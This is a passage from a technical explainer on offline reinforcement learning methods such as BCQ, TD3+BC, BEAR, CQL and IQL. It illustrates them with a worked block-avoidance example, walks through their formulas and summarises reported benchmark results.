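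| Proposal | Edited action, accurate critic | Estimate | Edited action, faulty critic | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.78 | −0.81 | 0.82 | −0.81 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

With the accurate critic, BCQ takes the action 0.84. The editing network moves the action 0.03 as far as it can, to 0.08, but 0.08 still hits the block.

The faulty critic assigns a value of 5.00 to a speed of 0.40, although no attempt can earn more than 1. No recording contains a speed near 0.40, and moving at that speed would drive the hand into the block's corner. Because a network's output changes smoothly, the critic also overvalues nearby speeds.

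An unconstrained actor would move to 0.40 and ruin the attempt. If both critics shared the error, the target for the previous step would be 0.99 × 5.00 = 4.95, and the overestimate would start to spread. BCQ can only choose speeds from −0.83 to −0.73, from −0.02 to 0.08 and from 0.75 to 0.85. The error lowers the last proposal to 0.75, where the true value is, say, 0.86, which is 0.04 below that of the best choice. Because of these limits, the largest estimate that can enter a target is 0.95.

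The bound does not protect against critic errors close to a proposed action. If the critic had assigned a value of 5.00 to a speed of 0.05 instead, BCQ would have driven into the block.

### Between imitation and Q-learning

With *n* = 1 and β = 0, BCQ takes the action its generative model produces, which is a form of behaviour cloning. When β is as wide as the action range (2 for speeds from −1 to 1), the editing network can turn any proposal into any other action, and BCQ behaves much like DDPG. If *n* is also very large, BCQ approaches ordinary Q-learning.

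Raising *n* alone brings in rarer actions, though only ones the generative model can produce. If 2% of proposals are slips, the chance that at least one of *n* proposals is a slip is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for *n* = 10 and 87% for *n* = 100. Slips are harmless if the critic is accurate, but if it overvalues them, drawing more proposals makes BCQ more likely to choose one.

Fujimoto and colleagues varied the edit bound β on expert data and found that performance clearly dropped and value estimates became less stable as β grew. An expert's actions leave little to improve, so larger edits mostly give the critic's errors more influence over the chosen action. The researchers suggest making β small enough to keep actions near the proposals, but large enough to learn something when the data include exploration.

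### Results on simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on simulated walking and hopping robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They used the three experiments in which DDPG had failed (final buffer, concurrent and imitation) and added a fourth with imperfect demonstrations. In the fourth, an expert recorded only 100,000 steps, taking random actions 30% of the time and adding Gaussian noise (0.3) to the other actions.

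BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy in every experiment using one set of hyperparameters, and its value estimates were stable. It also beat all the other methods except in the imitation experiment, where behaviour cloning did best. That is unsurprising, since copying is hard to improve on when the data contains only an expert's actions, without noise.

With the imperfect demonstrations, BCQ did much better than the noisy demonstrator, while cloning and the standard reinforcement learning algorithms did poorly. Averaging probably explains part of cloning's failure. If random actions average to zero and make up 30% of the data, a network that minimises squared error will output about 70% of the expert's action, so an expert speed of 0.80 becomes 0.56. BCQ can sample several actions and use the critic to discard the bad ones.

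Fujimoto and colleagues measured the behaviour policy by the average return in the dataset. The noise lowers that average, so a policy can beat it without beating the expert.

The BCQ paper also tested an approach without a generative model. It trained ensembles of four or ten critics on expert data from the hopping robot and had the policy choose actions on which the critics agreed. If disagreement were a perfect measure of unfamiliarity, this policy would have imitated the expert. The value estimates became stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ.

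BCQ can learn small tasks without good demonstrations. Trained on random data, BCQ and DDPG both learned to swing up the pendulum and reach with the two-joint arm, and BCQ did better at reaching.

### Discrete BCQ

In an Atari game there are few enough actions for a network to estimate the probability of each one. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore simplified BCQ for their Atari benchmark, replacing both the sampling and the edits with a cut-off. A behaviour-cloning network *G* estimates how likely the behaviour policy was to take each action, and the policy becomes

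π(*s*) = the action with the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) among those with *G*(*a*|*s*) / max *G*(·|*s*) > τ,

where τ = 0.3. The target applies the same restriction to the next action. Suppose *G* gives four actions probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.14 and 0.06. Dividing by 0.50 gives 1, 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12, so only the two likeliest actions remain, whatever the critic's estimates for the others. Using a ratio avoids excluding everything when the behaviour policy was undecided. If ten actions each have a probability of 0.1, all ten remain. Setting τ to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and raising it towards 1 gives imitation.

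Discrete BCQ beat every other method in all nine games, but in most of them it only matched a noise-free version of the DQN agent that had collected the data. Fujimoto and colleagues call this closer to "robust imitation" than to true offline reinforcement learning.

The data collection method makes that result almost inevitable. The DQN agent acted at random 20% of the time in four-fifths of the episodes and 0.1% of the time in the rest, or roughly 16% overall. In a game with six actions, the agent's preferred action would make up about 87% of the records in a given state and each of the others about 2.7%. Each other action is therefore about 0.03 times as frequent as the preferred one, a tenth of the threshold. With a perfectly accurate clone, BCQ would exclude every action except the preferred one and could only copy the agent. It can depart from the agent only where the clone's predictions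 are uncertain.

### Removing the edits

*EMaQ* (expected-max Q-learning; Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu, 2020) removes BCQ's editing network, so there is no β to set. It samples *N* actions from a model of the behaviour policy and takes the one with the highest estimated value, both to act and to compute the target.

They prove several properties for the tabular case. With *N* = 1, the learned values are those of the behaviour policy. A larger *N* never gives a worse policy, and as *N* grows, the result approaches the best policy within the behaviour policy's support. The remaining gap in value is at most

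γ/(1 − γ) × maxₛ Δ(*s*, *N*),

where Δ(*s*, *N*) is the value of the best supported action in *s* minus the expected value of the best of *N* samples. If the best actions have a probability of at least *p* in every state, *N* samples all miss them with a probability of at most (1 − *p*)ᴺ. In the block task, where values lie between 0 and 1, Δ can't exceed that probability. For *p* = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the gap is about 13 at *N* = 100, which guarantees nothing, and about 0.03 at *N* = 400.

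In practice, far fewer samples were enough. On most of D4RL's walking and hopping datasets, using five samples matched or beat the best previous results. With data from a random policy on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, choosing the best of five uniformly random actions at each step raised the return from 0 to 2,000.

Ghasemipour and colleagues then compared the methods on harder D4RL tasks, giving BCQ and EMaQ the same kind of pretrained generative model. The table shows each method's score with its best settings for each task.

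| Task | Behaviour cloning | BCQ | EMaQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, complete demonstrations | 27.2 | 26.5 | 36.9 |
| Kitchen, partial demonstrations | 46.2 | 69.3 | 74.6 |
| Kitchen, mixed demonstrations | 52.5 | 65.5 | 70.8 |
| Smallest AntMaze | 59.0 | 25.5 | 91.0 |
| Smallest AntMaze, diverse data | 58.8 | 68.0 | 94.0 |
| Pen, cloned data | 24.5 | 43.8 | 27.9 |

On the kitchen and maze tasks, BCQ's edits seem to have been unnecessary or harmful. In the smallest maze, BCQ at first improved to nearly EMaQ's level, then got drastically worse with more training. Edits that followed errors in the critic would explain this, but Ghasemipour and colleagues did not isolate the cause. In the larger mazes, all the methods scored close to zero. The edits do seem to have helped on the pen task, in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen. A hand has many joints, so good combinations of movements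 may be hard to find by sampling alone.

Most of BCQ's benefit seems to come from choosing among familiar actions. Edits are easier to justify when the generative model rarely produces the exact action needed and the critic is reliable near the sampled actions.

### Where BCQ breaks

BCQ relies on its generative model, a VAE, to produce only familiar actions, but the VAE can fail to do so. In the block task, the data contain speeds near −0.8 and 0.8, but a decoder that varies smoothly with *z* may produce 0.40 for some intermediate values of *z*. Once 0.40 is proposed, the edit bound no longer keeps the critic's error at that speed out of the target. Fujimoto and colleagues suspected this kind of failure on HalfCheetah. With slightly different hyperparameters, BCQ's value estimates became unstable on some seeds after 750,000 or more training steps, although the policy still performed well.

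EMaQ's performance depended heavily on its generative model. Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced their usual model, which generates an action one dimension at a time, with a VAE. The two models scored almost the same when used alone as policies, but EMaQ did much worse with the VAE, and more samples no longer brought steady improvement. A clone that usually acts well can still produce an occasional strange action, and choosing the highest-valued of many samples tends to select the strange actions that the critic overvalues. Even with the original model, performance on mixed medium and expert data tended to fall as the number of samples, *N*, grew.

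Drawing fewer samples reduces that risk but makes good actions easier to miss. If the best move makes up 1% of the recorded actions, ten samples will include it about 10% of the time. An edit of 0.05 can't turn a move round the left of the block into a move round the right, so BCQ depends on sampling for any large change in behaviour.

BCQ also has a weakness in rare states. It screens actions by their estimated probability in a given state, so if the data contain only one visit to a state, the action taken there gets a probability of 100%, even though its estimated value may come from one lucky outcome. Liu and colleagues tested the tabular version of BCQ on small problems designed to expose this weakness. More data at first made BCQ less likely to find the best policy, because rare, misleading events began to appear in the dataset. It recovered only when there was enough data to estimate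 those events properly. They propose requiring the combination of state and action to be common enough in the data. BCQ's preference for the lower of two critics' estimates should help in the same way, but only if the estimates differ.

BCQ also performs poorly on human demonstrations. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared it with plain behaviour cloning on simulated arm tasks. On data from partly trained agents, BCQ lifted a cube in 91.3% of attempts, against 65.3% for cloning. On 200 demonstrations from one skilled operator, it fitted a square nut onto a rod in 50.0% of attempts, against 78.7% for cloning. On demonstrations from six operators of mixed skill, the figures were 14.0% and 52.7%.

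They also built a dataset that should have suited BCQ, with one successful and one failed human attempt from each starting position. Cloning copies both, whereas a good critic should learn to distinguish them. BCQ still did worse than cloning, with 44.7% against 64.0%. Mandlekar and colleagues call the poor results on human data surprising and leave the gap to future work. One possible cause is the critic. BCQ chooses among familiar actions, but it still needs value estimates accurate enough to rank them. If the ranking is bad, picking at random from the clone can work better.

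This sampling also adds computation. For each batch of 100 records, BCQ generates 1,000 proposals and runs each through the editing network and both critics. When it acts, it generates another ten at each step. EMaQ has no editing network, but it was tested with up to 400 samples per state and generated each sample one dimension at a time, so it trained more slowly than the methods it was meant to simplify.

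## TD3+BC and other penalties for leaving the data

BCQ needs a generative model, an editing network and at least ten proposed actions for every decision. TD3+BC (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) uses only the actor and critics of ordinary TD3 and adds one term to the actor's objective, a penalty on the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one.

### One extra term

TD3 trains its actor to maximise *Q*(*s*, π(*s*)). TD3+BC draws records (*s*, *a*) from the dataset and trains the actor to maximise the average of

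λ*Q*(*s*, π(*s*)) − (π(*s*) − *a*)².

The squared distance is the usual loss for behaviour cloning (BC). With λ = 0, training is pure BC, and as λ grows, it approaches plain TD3. (BCQ uses a different λ to mix its two critics.) The critics train exactly as in TD3, with targets that use the actor's next action, so the penalty protects them only indirectly, by keeping that action near the data.

A fixed λ would suit some tasks and fail on others. The squared distance can't exceed 4 per dimension, but the size of *Q* depends on how someone happened to scale the reward. If the block task paid 100 instead of 1, every value would be 100 times larger, and a λ that used to balance the two terms would make the penalty negligible. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set

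λ = α / mean|*Q*|,

with α = 2.5, and recompute the mean for each training batch of 256 records. The weighted estimates then have an average size of 2.5 whatever the reward scale.

The only other change is that TD3+BC normalises each feature of the state by subtracting its mean over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. A joint angle that varies by 0.1 and a speed that varies by 10 then reach the network on the same scale.

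### How far the policy moves

Suppose the critic's estimate changes with slope *g* around the recorded action *a*. For an action *x* in one dimension, the objective is

λ[*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *g*(*x* − *a*)] − (*x* − *a*)².

Its derivative is λ*g* − 2(*x* − *a*), which is zero at

*x* = *a* + λ*g*/2.

If mean|*Q*| is 100, then λ is 0.025, and a slope of 40 in *Q* shifts the action by 0.5. If a critic error makes the slope ten times steeper, the formula gives a shift of 5, and only the action limits of −1 and 1 stop the policy. A hard edit bound would limit the shift to 0.05 in both cases, but it would also apply when the critic was right.

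The scaling of λ protects against errors that multiply all the estimates by the same factor. If they all double, the slope doubles but λ halves, so the shift stays the same. An error confined to a few states barely changes the mean, so the scaling does not correct it.

The faulty critic in the BCQ example assigned a value of 5.00 to a speed of 0.40, which hits the block. If mean|*Q*| is 0.9, λ is about 2.8. Moving from a recorded speed of 0.80 to 0.40 incurs a penalty of 0.16, which an extra 0.06 of estimated value is enough to offset. The faulty critic's estimate rises by about 70 times that amount. TD3+BC works only if such errors are rare close to recorded actions, where the data constrain the critic's estimates.

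Fujimoto and Gu suggest lowering λ if the value estimates diverge and raising it if the policy performs no better than the behaviour policy.

### Results on D4RL

Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on five datasets for each of three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d). They compared it with CQL, which lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions, and Fisher-BRC, which builds its critic on a generative model of the data.

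| Method | Total score, 15 tasks | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 979.3 | 39 min |
| Fisher-BRC | 974.6 | 2 h 12 min |
| CQL | 764.3 | 4 h 11 min |
| Behaviour cloning | 595.3 | not reported |

TD3+BC's lead over Fisher-BRC is much smaller than the variation between random seeds, so the two are effectively tied. The total for CQL may be too low, because its public code scored worse than the CQL paper had reported.

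TD3+BC gained most over cloning on mediocre data. With medium data, it scored 99.5 on Hopper, compared with 30.0 for cloning, and 79.7 on Walker2d, compared with 11.4. With expert data, the two methods were almost level on HalfCheetah and Hopper, where cloning already scored above 100. With random data, TD3+BC scored only 10.2 on HalfCheetah, 11.0 on Hopper and 1.4 on Walker2d, which is unsurprising because it pulls the policy towards the actions in the data, and these were random.

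Removing the cloning term ruined performance except on some of the random datasets, while removing state normalisation did much less harm. The setting α = 2.5 was chosen from trials on two Hopper datasets with a single seed, yet it worked across all 15 tasks. Values of 2 and 3 gave practically the same results, but 1 and 4 reduced performance on some tasks.

TD3+BC did badly in the larger AntMaze mazes. It scored 78.6 and 71.4 in the smallest maze on its two datasets, but at most 10.6 in the medium maze and almost nothing in the large one.

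Fujimoto and Gu also noticed that a single trained policy could do well in one episode and badly in the next. They ran each final policy for ten episodes and compared the worst with the average. A policy that TD3 had trained online was consistent, but policies from every offline method they tested varied widely between episodes. Performance also varied between evaluations late in training, so the result depended on when training stopped. Random action choices can't explain the differences between episodes for TD3+BC, whose policy is deterministic. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the policies generalise poorly to states outside the data because the policies never run during training. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a deployed robot's next attempt will go well.

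### Penalising the actor, the critic or both

TD3+BC is a special case of BRAC (behaviour-regularised actor-critic), a framework from *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*. BRAC allows any measure of distance *D* between the policy and the behaviour policy. The actor maximises *Q* minus a multiple of *D*, and the designer can also subtract the penalty in the critic's target:

*r* + γ[*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − α*D*(π‖μ at *s′*)].

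If the penalty is only in the actor's objective, the policy is penalised only for its distance from the data in the current state. Adding the penalty to the critic's target also lowers the value of actions that lead to states where the policy departs from the data. For example, a penalty of 0.05 at each of the next ten steps lowers an action's value by about 0.47 after discounting.

In tests on four simulated robots, with five datasets each, putting the penalty in the value usually worked slightly better but was slightly more sensitive to its settings. BCQ improved on the policy that had collected the data but always did clearly worse than a KL penalty in the value.

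The settings mattered most, especially the strength of the penalty and the actor's learning rate. This is a problem for offline learning, because the obvious way to choose between settings is to run the resulting policies. The critic's estimates could not replace that test, because even in runs where they stayed within a reasonable range, higher average estimates did not reliably mean better performance.

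Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two penalties in ReBRAC. It uses the squared distance in both places but gives each its own weight. The actor maximises *Q*(*s*, π(*s*)) − *w*₁(π(*s*) − *a*)², and the critic's target is

*r* + γ[*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *w*₂(*a′* − *â′*)²],

where *â′* is the action recorded in the next state. ReBRAC also adds a third hidden layer to the networks and layer normalisation to the critics, which rescales the numbers passing between layers. It uses larger training batches for the walking and hopping tasks, and raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999 for AntMaze.

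To find out which changes mattered, Tarasov and colleagues removed them one at a time and averaged the scores over 36 D4RL datasets.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 72.2 |
| Without the critic's penalty | 71.5 |
| Without the extra layer | 61.9 |
| Without layer normalisation | 38.0 |
| Without the actor's penalty | 11.4 |
| TD3+BC with a retuned penalty | 58.3 |

The actor's penalty is essential, while the critic's adds almost nothing. Most of the improvement over TD3+BC comes from changes unrelated to distance from the data. Layer normalisation probably helps because it limits how extreme the critic's estimates become outside the data, an effect other researchers had reported. In AntMaze, lowering the discount factor γ from 0.999 back to 0.99 cut the score from 75.3 to 21.0. A reward 500 steps away is multiplied by 0.61 when γ = 0.999 but by only 0.007 when γ = 0.99, so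 with the lower γ a robot far from the goal has almost nothing to learn from.

### The averaging problem

As in plain behaviour cloning, squared distance pulls the policy towards the average when the recorded actions disagree. If half the operators moved at −0.8 and half at 0.8, the average penalty for an action *x* is

½(*x* + 0.8)² + ½(*x* − 0.8)² = *x*² + 0.64.

This is lowest at *x* = 0, an action nobody took.

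An accurate critic can outweigh this. With λ = 2.8, going right is better for the policy if the critic's estimate for 0.8 exceeds its estimate for 0 by at least 0.23, and the true difference is about 0.85. But training moves the actor along the local slope of the critic. Near 0 every action hits the block, so the slope may be flat and leave the policy stuck. Even if the policy moves right, the pull towards 0 remains, so if the critic's estimates peak at exactly 0.8, the policy will settle a little short of it.

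A stochastic policy can have the same problem. If its actions follow a normal distribution, a maximum-likelihood fit to these data has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so the most likely action again hits the block.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets*, tested how much mixed data hurt TD3+BC by adding random data to better D4RL datasets. On Walker2d, TD3+BC scored 105.7 with expert data alone and 3.5 after they added random data to the full expert dataset. On HalfCheetah, its score fell only from 105.7 to 89.8.

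The alternative starts from *D*(π‖μ), which encourages the policy to settle on one group of actions. The practical version subtracts a second squared distance, measured to the midpoint of two randomly drawn recorded actions, to push the policy away from that midpoint. It also weakens the penalty in states where the recorded actions vary widely. Across nine mixed datasets, its average score was 62.0, compared with 49.4 for TD3+BC.

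Avoiding the middle may not explain this gain. Cai and colleagues give the two squared distances equal weight. If the whole dataset consisted of the actions −0.8 and 0.8, the average squared distance to a midpoint would be *x*² + 0.32. Subtracting it from *x*² + 0.64 would leave a constant, so the penalty would pull the policy towards neither 0 nor 0.8. Some of the improvement may come from a looser penalty.

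### BEAR and shared support

A support constraint avoids averaging in principle, because it allows −0.8 and 0.8 but not 0. Kumar and colleagues built BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) on this idea. They prove a bound on how far the learned policy's value can be from the best possible. With γ = 0.99, it is

9,900 × *C* × (critic's error on the data) + 100 × (value lost by excluding the best actions).

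The number *C* measures how far the allowed policies can stray from the states in the data. It is 1 if the learner can only copy the behaviour policy, and it can be infinite if the learner can reach states that are not in the data. Allowing rarer actions raises *C* but makes the constraint less likely to exclude a good action.

In practice, BEAR measures distance with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares samples through a similarity function *k* that is 1 for identical actions and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

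MMD² = average *k*(policy, policy) − 2 × average *k*(policy, data) + average *k*(data, data).

BEAR raises the weight on this distance whenever the average MMD exceeds 0.05 and lowers it otherwise.

How well MMD represents support depends on how quickly the similarity falls as actions get further apart. If it falls so fast that −0.8, 0 and 0.8 have zero similarity to one another, MMD² is 1.5 for a policy that always hits the block, 0.5 for one that always goes right, and 0 for one that goes left and right equally often. MMD then correctly gives the largest penalty to hitting the block, but it also penalises always going right, even though the data include that action. If the similarity falls very slowly, MMD mostly compares the averages of the two sets of actions, and the averaging problem returns. Kumar and colleagues estimate MMD from only about five samples at a time, which they argue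 makes it behave more like a test of support.

BEAR beat BCQ and plain TD3 by large margins on data from partly trained policies. On random data, BCQ did poorly because it stayed too close to its clone of the behaviour policy, while plain TD3 often did well, as one would expect if the data cover all actions. On near-optimal data, BEAR matched the policy that generated the data. Its performance still sometimes declined in long training runs.

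*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* casts doubt on the explanation. In its experiments with BEAR's recommended threshold, the weight on MMD rose throughout training, which means the policy almost never satisfied the constraint. BEAR was in effect applying a large penalty, and a fixed weight worked slightly better. Distances designed to compare support brought no clear benefit. The paper suggests that noise in the behaviour policy leads to more varied states, not to many different actions in the same state, so constraining support may rarely differ from constraining similarity on these robots.

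### Reweighting the recorded actions

With a KL penalty, one can write down the best policy exactly. For a single state, the problem is to choose probabilities π(*a*) that maximise

Σ π(*a*)*Q*(*a*) − α Σ π(*a*) log [π(*a*)/μ(*a*)],

where the probabilities must sum to 1. Here α is the weight on the penalty, so a larger α keeps the policy closer to the data, the opposite of α in TD3+BC. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so the derivative must be the same number *c* for every action:

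*Q*(*a*) − α log [π(*a*)/μ(*a*)] − α = *c*.

Solving for π(*a*) gives

π(*a*) = μ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/α) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy keeps the recorded actions but makes the better ones more frequent.

In the block task, suppose the critic values going left at 0.82, right at 0.90 and straight at 0.05.

| | Left | Right | Straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded share | 49% | 49% | 2% |
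| α = 1 | 47.6% | 51.5% | 0.9% |
| α = 0.1 | 31.0% | 69.0% | under 0.001% |
| α = 0.01 | 0.03% | 99.97% | practically 0 |

An action with μ(*a*) = 0 keeps a probability of 0 however much the critic overvalues it, but overvaluing a rare action can still make it likely. If the critic valued going straight at 5.00, the probability of going straight would be 56% even with α = 1.

One way to reach this policy is to clone a weighted dataset. The records are samples from μ, so weighting each one by exp(*Q*/α) makes the dataset resemble a sample from the improved policy. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019), or AWR, uses exp(*A*/α) instead, where the advantage *A* is the return observed after an action minus the average return from that state. With α = 0.1, an action that did 0.2 better than average gets about 55 times the weight of one that did 0.2 worse.

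*AWAC* (advantage-weighted actor-critic, 2020) replaces the observed returns with a critic trained by temporal differences. Neither method needs a model of the behaviour policy, and both update the actor using only recorded actions, so the actor never follows the critic's gradient towards an unfamiliar action. AWAC was designed for offline-to-online learning, where fitting a separate model of the behaviour policy can make a learner too conservative to benefit from new data.

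Weighting doesn't remove the averaging problem if the policy can represent only one group of actions. With α = 0.1 in the table, a normal distribution fitted to the weighted data has its mean at 0.69 × 0.8 − 0.31 × 0.8 = 0.30, which still hits the block.

Implementation details have a large effect here, as they did for ReBRAC. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023) re-implemented a related method, critic-regularised regression. Better implementation choices raised its total score on D4RL's walking and hopping tasks from 525.2 to 702.3. Adding a second critic and layer normalisation helped most.

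### Flow Q-learning

A flow policy can represent both routes round the block, because different starting noise leads to different actions. It is hard to improve with a critic, because each action takes several flow steps and the gradient of *Q* has to be backpropagated through all of them, which is slow and often unstable.

*Flow Q-Learning* (2025) avoids this by training two policies. A flow policy learns from the data by cloning alone. A separate one-step policy, π(*s*, *z*), turns the state and noise *z* directly into an action, and maximises

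*Q*(*s*, π(*s*, *z*)) − *w*(π(*s*, *z*) − flow(*s*, *z*))².

The agent needs only the one-step policy to act, so acting is fast too. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this approach with methods that use the critic to change what the flow itself learns.

The penalty is still a squared distance, but both policies receive the same noise *z*. If one *z* leads the flow to −0.8 and another leads it to 0.8, the one-step policy has to stay near −0.8 for the first and near 0.8 for the second. It never has to match both with a single action, so the penalty doesn't pull it towards 0.

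This can also preserve the worse route. If going right is better, the one-step policy should send every *z* to the right. But small updates would have to move the action from −0.8 to 0.8 through values that hit the block, so the policy may keep going left half the time. BCQ can avoid this by sampling both routes and comparing their estimated values.

### Does cloning poor actions cap performance?

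*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a penalty like TD3+BC's keeps the policy from the best action whenever the recorded action is worse. The argument is short. At the best action the critic's slope is zero, but the penalty still pulls towards the recorded action, so the policy can't settle there. (If the best action lies at the limit of the range, a steep enough critic can still push the policy all the way to it.)

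The paper illustrates this with a one-step task in which actions have two dimensions, the value of an action is minus its squared distance from (0, 0), and the data centre on (2, 2). If every recorded action were exactly (2, 2), mean|*Q*| would be 8 and λ would be 0.31, so TD3+BC would settle at about (1.52, 1.52), three-quarters of the way from the best action to the data. In the experiment, every standard form of cloning penalty ended between the data and the best action. Weighted maximum likelihood came closest to the best action.

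Proximal Action Replacement (PAR) changes the action that the actor has to imitate. Halfway through training, it starts comparing the recorded action with the output of a slowly updated copy of the actor. If moving towards the copy's action agrees better with the direction in which *Q* increases, PAR uses that action as the cloning target instead. It then multiplies the penalty by

exp(−|*Q*(*s*, *â*) − *V*(*s*)| / (τσ(*s*))),

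where *â* is the replacement, *V* and σ are the learned mean and spread of the values of recorded actions, and τ is a setting. With τ = 0.5, a replacement whose value lies one spread from the mean gets a weight of 0.14.

PAR raised TD3+BC's average score on nine walking and hopping tasks from 75.3 to 87.7. Without its weighting of replacement actions, PAR averaged 74.3, below plain TD3+BC. The weighting is supposed to prevent instability, but it is not obvious why it should. When a replacement action is doubtful, the weighting weakens the pull towards it without restoring the pull towards the recorded action, so the critic has more influence in that state.

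The gains were uneven. Hopper's score rose from 60.9 to 101.4 on medium-replay data and from 59.3 to 101.8 on medium data, and the three Hopper tasks account for about 86% of the total improvement. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the score rose only from 48.3 to 49.5. PAR also used a different τ for each type of dataset, while TD3+BC kept its standard settings. PAR raised TD3+BC's score from 0 to 20.0 in the kitchen tasks and from 0.2 to 2.0 in AntMaze.

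*Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Adaptive Weighted Constraint, which keeps the recorded actions but gives more weight to those near the policy's current action. Each action's weight is roughly 1 divided by its squared distance from the policy's action. The method drops actions with very low weights and trains a network to output the weighted geometric median of the rest, which is the point with the smallest total weighted distance to them. The actor's penalty is then based on the distance between its action and that point.

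If the policy moves at 0.5 in the block task, the action 0.8 gets 95% of the weight and −0.8 gets 5%. The median is 0.8, so the policy no longer drifts towards 0. However, a policy that starts on the left would stay there, because the weights depend on distance, not value.

Chen and colleagues report the best score on five of nine walking and hopping tasks. Their scores average 90.3, against 75.3 for TD3+BC. An earlier method that also favours recorded actions near the policy averages 90.1 in the same comparison, so the median may add little. Conflicting behaviour policies may also not be the main reason for the gain, because Hopper's score rose by 30.6 points on medium data, which come from a single policy. That is a larger rise than on any of the medium-expert datasets, which mix two policies.

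ReBRAC's results suggest that the ceiling from imitating recorded actions wasn't what held TD3+BC back on Hopper. ReBRAC also imitates those actions, without replacing or reweighting any of them, and Tarasov and colleagues report that it scores 102.0 on Hopper's medium data and 98.1 on its medium-replay data. TD3+BC with a retuned penalty scored only 60.9 and 55.1.

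## Conservative value estimates

A distance penalty like TD3+BC's holds the actor back but leaves the critic's mistakes in place. Conservative methods work on the critic instead. They lower its estimates for unfamiliar actions and let the actor maximise those estimates freely, so the policy stays near the data because everything else has a low value. (BRAC's value penalty also lowers estimates, but it has to measure the policy's distance from the data to do so.)

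### Conservative Q-Learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CQL, which adds one term to the critic's loss:

α × (average *Q* over the policy's actions − average *Q* over the recorded actions).

The rest of the loss is half the usual squared error between estimate and target. In each recorded state, the new term pushes estimates down for actions the policy would take and up for actions in the data. If the critic is a table, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the new estimate exactly:

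*Q*(*s*, *a*) = target − α[π(*a*|*s*)/μ(*a*|*s*) − 1].

An action therefore loses value only if the policy takes it more often than the behaviour policy did. In the block task, suppose an error in a later state has raised the target for going straight to 1.20, and the policy now goes straight 60% of the time. With α = 0.05, one update gives these results.

| | Left | Right | Straight |
|---|---|---|---|
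| Recorded share | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Policy's share | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| True value | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Target | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Change from the penalty | +0.04 | +0.02 | −1.45 |
| New estimate | 0.86 | 0.92 | −0.25 |

The estimate for going right is now the highest. The average estimate over the policy's actions is 0.21, below the true average of 0.38, even though the estimates for left and right are each too high.

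Kumar and colleagues prove that this holds in general. In every recorded state, the average estimate over the policy's actions is no higher than the true value, provided α is large enough to outweigh the errors that come from having few records. The required α shrinks as data accumulate. The proof also assumes that the behaviour policy gives every action some probability, and a further result for the full algorithm requires the policy to change slowly. The analysis covers tables, linear critics and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general.

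In practice, the lower bound held on the three Hopper datasets where it was checked. The table shows the predicted value minus the return the policy actually earned.

| Hopper data | CQL | CQL without the upward push | BEAR | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 66 | 24,050 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 1,399 | 2,470 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 4 | 885,000 |

Without the upward push, the bound applies to each action separately, but the estimates are much lower than they need to be.

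When Q-values are stored in a table, CQL is equivalent to a distance penalty. It maximises the policy's return in the environment estimated from the data, minus a multiple of Σ π(π/μ − 1). That sum is 1.04 for a policy that always goes right and 49 for one that always goes straight, so it penalises rare actions far more heavily than KL divergence does (0.71 and 3.91). With the targets above and α = 0.05, the best policy goes right 65% of the time, left 26% and straight 9%.

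The most common version replaces the average over the policy's actions with a soft maximum, log Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*), which lowers the highest estimates most. It needs no model of the behaviour policy and adds about 20 lines of code to SAC.

### Implicit Q-Learning

CQL still computes its targets from the policy's next action, which may be missing from the data. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid this by training the critic on recorded actions alone. Their method, IQL, learns a second network, *V*(*s*), that estimates how good the better recorded actions in a state are. For each record, its loss is

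|τ − 1(*u* < 0)| × *u*², where *u* = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*),

and 1(*u* < 0) is 1 if *u* is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5 this is ordinary squared error, and *V* becomes the average value of the recorded actions. At τ = 0.9, an action better than *V* counts nine times as much as one that is worse by the same amount, which pulls *V* upwards. The result is an expectile, a kind of lopsided average.

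When the values are 0.82 for left, 0.90 for right and 0.05 for straight, *V* is 0.844 at τ = 0.5, 0.866 at τ = 0.7, 0.889 at τ = 0.9 and 0.899 at τ = 0.99, approaching the value of the best recorded action as τ approaches 1. If the critic wrongly outputs 5.00 for a speed of 0.40, the error never enters a target, because no record contains that speed.

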